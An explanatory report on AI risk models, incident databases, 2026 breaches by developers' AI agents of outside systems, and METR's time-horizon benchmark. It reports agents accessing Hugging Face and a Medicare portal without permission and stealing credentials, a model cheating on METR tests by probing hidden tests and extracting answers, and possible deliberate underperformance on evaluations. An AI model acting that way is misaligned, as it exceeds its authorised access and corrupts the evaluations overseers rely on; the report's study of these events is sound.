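Both proposals use Bayesian networks and differ mainly in what they try to represent. The scenario model from Murray and colleagues follows one kind of attack in detail and estimates the loss in dollars, so defenders can use it to see which stage to concentrate on. Jackson and colleagues start from a decision, such as whether to pause a release, and include whatever affects it, including defences. They illustrate their approach with phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

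Bayesian networks become harder to use as they grow. If ten yes-or-no factors affect an outcome, its table needs 1,024 probabilities, compared with 32 for five factors. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers changing their methods in response to better defences, which then change again. Each scenario model covers only a small part of the risk, so adding up a handful of them will probably give a figure below the true total.

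*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that the field will need several kinds of risk model. If models built on different assumptions agree, people can be more confident in the answer, though agreement counts for less if the models rely on the same experts or benchmarks. If the models disagree, the difference shows which assumptions matter.

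### Three unsolved problems

The hardest problem is validation, meaning checking a risk model against what happens. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes because none has occurred, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of estimating the risk.

Damage estimates for ordinary cybercrime should be easier to check, but the records are poor, as insurers have found. Sources disagree about losses, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers adopt AI, researchers will also lose their comparison group of attackers who don't use it. Researchers could partly address these problems by testing one link in a risk model at a time. For example, they could use the model to predict how much AI will help novices with a security exercise, publish the prediction, and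 then run a trial.

Dependence between steps is a problem because AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Nobody has the data to estimate all these relationships, so most current risk models treat the inputs as independent.

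Murray and colleagues partly avoid this by asking for the chance that each stage succeeds if the previous one did. But they do not connect the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. If the rise to 6% in the invented example also attracted another 100 groups, the annual loss would be $180 million instead of $90 million.

A mistake in the tests could affect every input to a risk model at once. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates based on its score will be too low, even if the rest of the risk model is sound. Murray and colleagues think this possibility could outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their risk models.

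The third problem is the quality of the expert estimates. Few people know both AI and cybercrime well, and those who do have little time to give hundreds of estimates. Skilled forecasters might help, but nobody has shown that they can judge what a given benchmark score means for a given stage of an attack. Simulated experts can produce many estimates cheaply, but using them is circular because AI systems are estimating the danger from AI systems much like themselves. They could share a blind spot, and a sufficiently capable system might have reasons to give a misleading answer.

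### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Such estimates can be criticized for false precision. A figure such as $45 million looks like a measurement even when it comes from multiplying several guesses, and people who repeat it will often leave out the caveats. Workshop participants worried that adding detail to a risk model could create "a false sense of accuracy", because the results would depend on more assumptions with little evidence behind them. The NRC had this problem with the summary of its reactor study.

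Murray and colleagues reply that judgments without numbers are no more certain and are harder to correct. If one expert says that AI "significantly" increases the danger and another says that it doesn't, they may disagree about the number of criminals, the chance of success, or only the meaning of "significantly". If both estimate each factor numerically, they can see where they differ and look for evidence about it. Numerical predictions can also be checked against actual losses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, the modelers have to reconsider their assumptions.

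The first part of this reply is convincing, and the team's own results support it. The human and simulated experts gave separate answers for each factor, so the team could see that they agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities. This would not have been visible if the experts had written only "high risk".

The second part is weaker. A tenfold increase in losses would be hard to miss, but a 50% increase could go unnoticed because ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. Even a visible increase would be difficult to attribute to AI, because AI models, attackers and defences all change at the same time. People can criticise the assumptions now, but nobody can yet test many of them.

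How much a tenfold disagreement about total damage matters depends on the decision. A security agency choosing which of two defences to pay for first only needs to know which one prevents more damage, and two risk models can give the same answer to that even if their totals differ by a factor of ten. A regulator that wanted to ban any AI model expected to cause more than $1 billion of damage a year would need the total itself. Two groups of experts who disagreed tenfold could put the same AI model on opposite sides of that limit, one at $300 million and the other at $3 billion.

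## Counting incidents

Risk models are hard to check partly because there are few good records of the losses AI has caused. The best-known public records of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds its own classifications, so the three amount to two collections.

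### What gets into the records

Anyone can send a report, often a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The AI need not be the only cause, but editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without it. They don't investigate the claims themselves, so an entry can rest on an unproven allegation.

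Editors record a near harm when something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. Editors also leave out most errors that occur only in tests, and they file general hazards, such as a newly found weakness in a type of model, as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that category after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue.

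The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. Nobody has to report either one. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automatic process in which a news service gathers over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the AI incidents and hazards. If articles about the same event suggest different labels, the event gets the most common one.

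The totals from the two collections are not comparable. The AI Incident Database held a little over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. The MIT tracker, which draws on it, covered more than 1,400 in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan, and 1,600 by November, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The OECD's overview gives no running total, only two different daily averages, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards. The lower average comes to about 3,650 a year, more than twice as many as the AI Incident Database has collected since it began.

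### Who decides how severe an incident was

Editors of the AI Incident Database apply a low threshold for inclusion. A chatbot that goes offline for an hour doesn't qualify, but a false citation that a lawyer files in court and later corrects may. Severity scores come from classifications added by people other than the editors. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes one of these classifications, in which two annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classified each incident independently and colleagues then reviewed their work.

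That is slow, so the MIT team has a language model read the reports and score each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on up to 13 types of harm, using a scale adapted from CSET's. The team has spot-checked the results but has not finished validating them systematically, and AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* calls the tool a proof of concept.

The OECD also uses a language model to rate each event's severity from three articles about it. As of September 2025, the model rated each event only once, when it entered the monitor. A breach first reported as minor would therefore keep its original score even if investigators later found that it was serious.

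Careful human annotators would avoid some of these errors, but they depend on the same reports. *Lessons for Editors* concludes that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, extent of harm and severity is unavoidable.

The scores also miss harm that builds up gradually. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scores above negligible for direct environmental damage. Yet environmental harm was one of the five risks to which Saeri and colleagues' expert panel gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The panel may have been wrong, but the tracker is poor evidence against it, because journalists can't report a data centre's yearly use of electricity and water as an accident.

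### Why more reports may not mean more risk

The number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several types of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. The records don't include the total amount of use, so they aren't enough to separate these explanations.

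The AI Incident Database notes that aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A count of deaths alone would hide much of that improvement, because air travel has grown.

The following invented example shows how reports can double while AI becomes safer for the average user.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
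| Reports per million users | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of harmful events that anyone reports | 5% | 10% |
| Actual harmful events | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful events per million users | 40 | 13 |

If reports double while the number of users triples, reports per user fall by a third. If the share of harmful events that people report has also doubled, the true number of events has stayed the same, and the rate per user has fallen by two-thirds.

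The same 400 reports could also hide an increase in harm. If the share of harmful events that people report had dropped to 2.5%, there would have been 16,000 such events in the second year, or 53 per million users. A government has reason to care about the total as well as the rate. If harmful events double while use triples, each user is safer but society suffers twice as much harm.

The share of AI incidents reported for each type of tool changes mainly because of press coverage. Tools for making images, video and voices account for around half of the incidents reported in the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. These tools may cause a lot of harm, but a fake video of a politician is also an easy news story, while an unfair loan decision may never reach a journalist. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sensibly treats its data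 as shares of media coverage.

Duplicates raise the count. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and according to the overview, later ones are likely to appear as separate events. A case with a slow investigation, a court hearing and a parliamentary inquiry could therefore count several times. Editors at the AI Incident Database attach later articles to the original incident, which avoids most duplicates. But they sometimes create one entry for a campaign, such as a series of frauds, and another for a notable event within it.

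Counts for recent months are too low because some incidents are discovered late. The AI Incident Database dates an incident by when it happened, so its count for June can keep rising for years. Near misses that stay inside a company are often left out. If an engineer stops an agent just before it deletes a customer's files, the event can enter either collection only if somebody makes it public.

Official figures also need careful interpretation. According to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, reported in October 2026 more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in a year, up 80%. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or a greater readiness to send warnings.

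### When developers' own agents broke in

In 2026, several developers found that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Some of these cases have better timelines than most entries in the databases.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others were told | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
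| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility publicly on 21 July | Stolen credentials |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unclear | Public disclosure on 30 July | Unauthorised access; harmful code ran on 15 systems |
| Google case | May | Unclear | Public confirmation in September | Unclear |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Email to the agency on 10 September; public announcement later that month | Agent read non-public files and wrote a test file; the agency shut the portal |

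The details about Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). For Google, at least three months passed between the event and its public confirmation, though the affected party may have known sooner.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the attack on its own systems. It reported the intrusion to the police and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only four days later, after asking Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learning that it had already done so, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A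 victim with weaker monitoring might not have known about the attack until OpenAI called.

Even basic facts took time to come out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training, and on the 26th it published a 37-page account alongside a 91-page analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The Medicare breach happened in June, so it fell outside that period.

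### Eighty-four days

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days from the access on 18 June to OpenAI's notice on 10 September. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the count there is 83 days.

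OpenAI contributed to the delay by being slow to notice the breach and slow to report it. It found the breach during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. During those 29 days, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying the Guardian, reports that nobody raised the breach at the meeting.

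OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and it accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company has some reason to check its facts before alarming a government, but Services Australia could have taken the portal offline based on a two-line warning, and OpenAI could have sent the details later.

The government then lost more time. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Information Age, citing documents tabled in parliament in November, reports that nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it. A deadline for companies would not have shortened the government's delay.

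The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the findings behind them. Outsiders can therefore read the recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting, but not the review's assessment of what went wrong or how serious it was. The police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

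### Scoring what could have happened

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences of the Medicare breach minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The evidence supports him, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed patients' records or personal information, and the portal held only aggregate statistics. The largest known consequence is the portal's permanent closure, and the agency is moving the public data elsewhere, as 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale* reports. The Hugging Face case was more serious because the agents stole cloud credentials, according to CyberScoop. Nobody has reported deaths or very large financial losses from any of the breaches.

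These cases would therefore probably score near the bottom of a scale that counts only actual harm. Such a score leaves out why the harm was small. At Hugging Face, the defenders caught the intrusion and cancelled the credentials. In Australia, the agent happened to get into a system that contained nothing very sensitive. Before that, according to Information Age, it had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The small harm in these cases is not a reason to expect that an agent would do little damage in a hospital's network.

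A run of mild outcomes provides some evidence, but there have been few cases. Counting Hugging Face, the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure and the Medicare portal, there have been five breaches without severe reported damage. If one breach in ten led to severe damage, and breaches were independent, there would still be a 59% chance of seeing no severe damage in five breaches.

There is no agreed way to score the harm that an incident could have caused. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) comes closest, with draft definitions of a "hazard" and a "serious hazard" for potential harm, alongside three levels for actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster). But somebody still has to judge how likely the worse outcome was. Two analysts might agree that an agent like the one in the Medicare case could have caused $50 million of damage in a more sensitive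 system, but one might put the chance of its reaching such a system at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Their expected losses would be $5 million and $50,000, which fall at different levels on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. The incident report may not contain anything that shows which estimate is right.

A more modest approach would record facts that don't require estimating a probability, such as what kind of access the agent gained, what the system contained, how long the access lasted, and who or what ended it. Investigators can establish most of these, and others could then apply whatever scale they prefer.

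### Do near misses predict disasters?

People who want companies to report near misses usually point to aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes, in addition to the reports that US law requires from the industry.

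The argument for studying near misses is that they often have the same causes as disasters and differ only in luck. They are also far more common, so investigators can find the causes before anybody dies. The 2026 breaches fit this reasoning quite well. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the company had noticed in June, it would have had a warning that its agents could get into outside systems, and perhaps time to tighten its controls. Nobody can say whether it would have done enough to prevent the July attack.

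The first of several doubts about applying the model to AI is that near misses do not always predict disasters, even in older industries. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe, but fewer slips and falls had little to do with the risk of an explosion. Similarly, fewer chatbot errors would be weak evidence about the chance of a biological attack.

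Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. The AI Incident Database points out that aviation has clear definitions, whereas researchers still dispute what counts as artificial intelligence. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, so lessons about it remain useful, but developers replace their leading AI models within months. Incidents are also easier to notice in aviation. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, while OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only after a review that covered billions of agent runs.

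AI companies also have less incentive than pilots to report incidents. A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA's scheme gets some protection from penalties, while an AI company that admits a breach may face lawsuits and lose customers to a rival that kept quiet. Australia's planned rules may copy the aviation approach, since companies that report promptly can expect some protection, according to HeadTopics. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A company that already discloses breaches has reason to support such a duty, because it would bind competitors too.

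These doubts mainly weaken the case for using near misses to forecast how often disasters will happen. They matter less when near misses are used to find faults, at least for agents that break into systems, where the small events and the feared large ones plausibly share causes. Even a rough forecast would need the number of runs as well as the number of breaches, because a low rate can still produce many breaches. For example, if a developer reported ten breaches in two billion runs, the rate would be one in 200 million. If its agents then completed 20 billion runs a year, that rate would imply about 100 breaches annually.

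## Measuring the length of tasks AI can do

Incident records cover harm that AI has already caused. To judge how soon more serious harm might become possible, researchers need a measure of ability they can track across generations of models. Ordinary benchmarks don't work well for this. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on the harder tests that replace them can't be compared with earlier scores.

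METR avoids this problem by using the time horizon, which AISI also applies to cyber tasks. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Policymakers now often see the resulting chart, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for Bengio and colleagues' report.

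A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

### From task times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** The current set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longest is to write a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice, and its instructions run to 3,000 words.
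2. **Time skilled people on them.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a single very slow person affects less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. **Run the model.** An AI agent attempts each task six times, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.
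4. **Check for cheating.** Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a good score without doing the task, and METR changes those scores.
5. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

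Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a success probability of one half), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h / t)^b, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor.

These invented results come from an agent that made 60 attempts at each length:

| Task length | Successes out of 60 | Success rate | Odds of success |
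|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 48 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so *b* is 1. They are even at one hour, so *h* is 60 minutes. For an eight-hour task, the curve predicts odds of 1 to 8, or a success rate of 11%. Real results scatter around the curve, so a computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

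A model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the invented agent reaches at 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap is wider for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, quotes METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a *b* of about 0.8, so GPT-5's curve is flatter than the invented one.

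The curve is flat because tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. The model fails some ten-minute tasks and completes some five-hour ones. METR therefore finds an 80% success rate only at task lengths so short that few tasks contain anything the model can't do.

Extending GPT-5's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had a scoring error that rejected correct answers, no model could reach 99% at any length.

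### From minutes to at least 16 hours

The first five rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
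| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

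In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures predate the correction, so the corrected value for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes. The correction matters little for the trend, because if horizons double every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

The width of the intervals is a bigger problem. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. But its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no improvement on Opus 4.5's central estimate to a twelvefold improvement, so a growth rate calculated from two consecutive models is unreliable.

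The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR moved from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

### How the doubling time changes the forecast

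The January results support three different doubling times, depending on where the trend line starts. The projected time to get from one horizon to another is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, roughly a working month, takes log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
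|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 443 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 663 days | January or February 2028 |

With a doubling time of 207 days, which is closer to the original estimate of seven months, the wait would be 700 days. The choice of period therefore moves the date by a year or more, even though all these calculations use the same chart.

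A trend fitted only to models since 2024 is based on models more like the next ones, but there are fewer of them, so a single odd result can change it. The longer series averages out more noise, but it includes GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph. METR tested several shapes of curve on models released up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It also saw no sign of a slowdown. However, growth that will later level off looks like steady doubling at first, so a good fit to past data can't rule out a future slowdown.

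The starting point is uncertain too. If the doubling time is 89 days, Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours implies a wait of 143 to 382 days. If the doubling time is 196 days, the wait is 314 to 842 days. Published forecasts of advanced AI often start from these numbers, so they have the same uncertainty, in addition to the uncertainty in their other assumptions.

### Few long tasks, and few timed people

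METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

The human times for the longest tasks are also the least reliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. It is expensive to pay a software engineer to spend days on a task they may not finish.

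ErnestScribbler (2026) reports in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than they affect the doubling times. METR's average times leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for those attempts increases the estimated task lengths, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours might then have a true horizon of 7 or 37 hours.

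Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense because if every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional, and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

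Another problem is that the difficulty of tasks for AI does not rise evenly with their length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI models, finds that difficulty hardly rises as the time humans need goes from about 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

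This casts some doubt on the 89-day doubling time. METR puts GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at about five or six minutes, so the period used to calculate that figure begins inside the flat stretch. Part of the fast pace may come from models crossing an easy part of the scale. Extending the 89-day trend beyond 16 hours assumes that the same pace holds where each doubling is harder to achieve.

### When a model cheats

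Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made one June 2026 result almost meaningless. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

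GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts those runs. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Such a spread comes from how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at very long tasks. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three, and gets a good score by cheating in four. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the four cheating runs as failures, 50% if they are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes. With so few long tasks, a change of that size can move the point where the curve crosses 50% by hundreds of hours.

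Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs may leave a sample with too many tasks that the model found easy to do honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for software engineering when it broke the test instead.

The cheating is itself evidence about risk. Extracting a hidden answer from a protected file takes skill, and an agent that does so in a test might also ignore limits in a company's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face the following month. But METR notes that the prompts in its test may influence how often a model cheats, so the test doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use.

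### Tests and real work

Critics have mostly objected that METR's tasks differ from real jobs. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. A computer can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few limit resources, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

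METR accepts most of the first point, and Witkin took his list of differences from METR's own paper. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work, not just whether it passes automatic tests. METR also says its tasks suit someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the code would often be faster, so the measured times probably overstate how long an expert needs.

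The objection about the sample weakens the horizon estimates more than it weakens the trend, because the doubling time changed little in ErnestScribbler's analysis. It would weaken the trend if the people who did the long tasks differed from those who did the short ones.

*The latest AI scaling graph*, published in Gary Marcus's newsletter in 2025, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a scale of difficulty. A task can take a person hours because it is tedious, or minutes because it relies on common sense that a machine lacks. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the time people took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. That is a good reply for the full range from seconds to hours, but Fithian's flat stretch shows that human time doesn't predict success on tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes.

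Company data now allow a more direct check. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data on the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to agents. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Projections from METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those projections implied.

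Some of that gap is in the projections, which estimate current horizons from a general index of AI capability and are not METR measurements. Some of it comes from the 80% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can fit METR's curve to these numbers by treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are not much to fit a curve to, and the 80% values lie well below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the fit suggests that Naam and his opponents can both be right about the data, since OpenAI's agents got much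 better at long tasks while the share of shorter tasks they failed stayed high.

It also confirms Naam's main point about the level. Even at a 50% success rate, a horizon of about two hours on real research is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from the spring. Results also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

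### METR's results from November 2026

On 5 November METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of test scores. METR attributes around 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but says this share is very uncertain.

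If time horizons sped up by the same factor, an 89-day doubling time would shrink to 47 days, and the step from 16 to 167 hours would take about five months. There are good reasons not to forecast on that basis. METR says the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and a company that is catching up can progress faster than the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that outsiders can't examine the evidence closely because Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary.

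Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which addresses two of the main complaints about the old set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

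In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, but the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are consistent with how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

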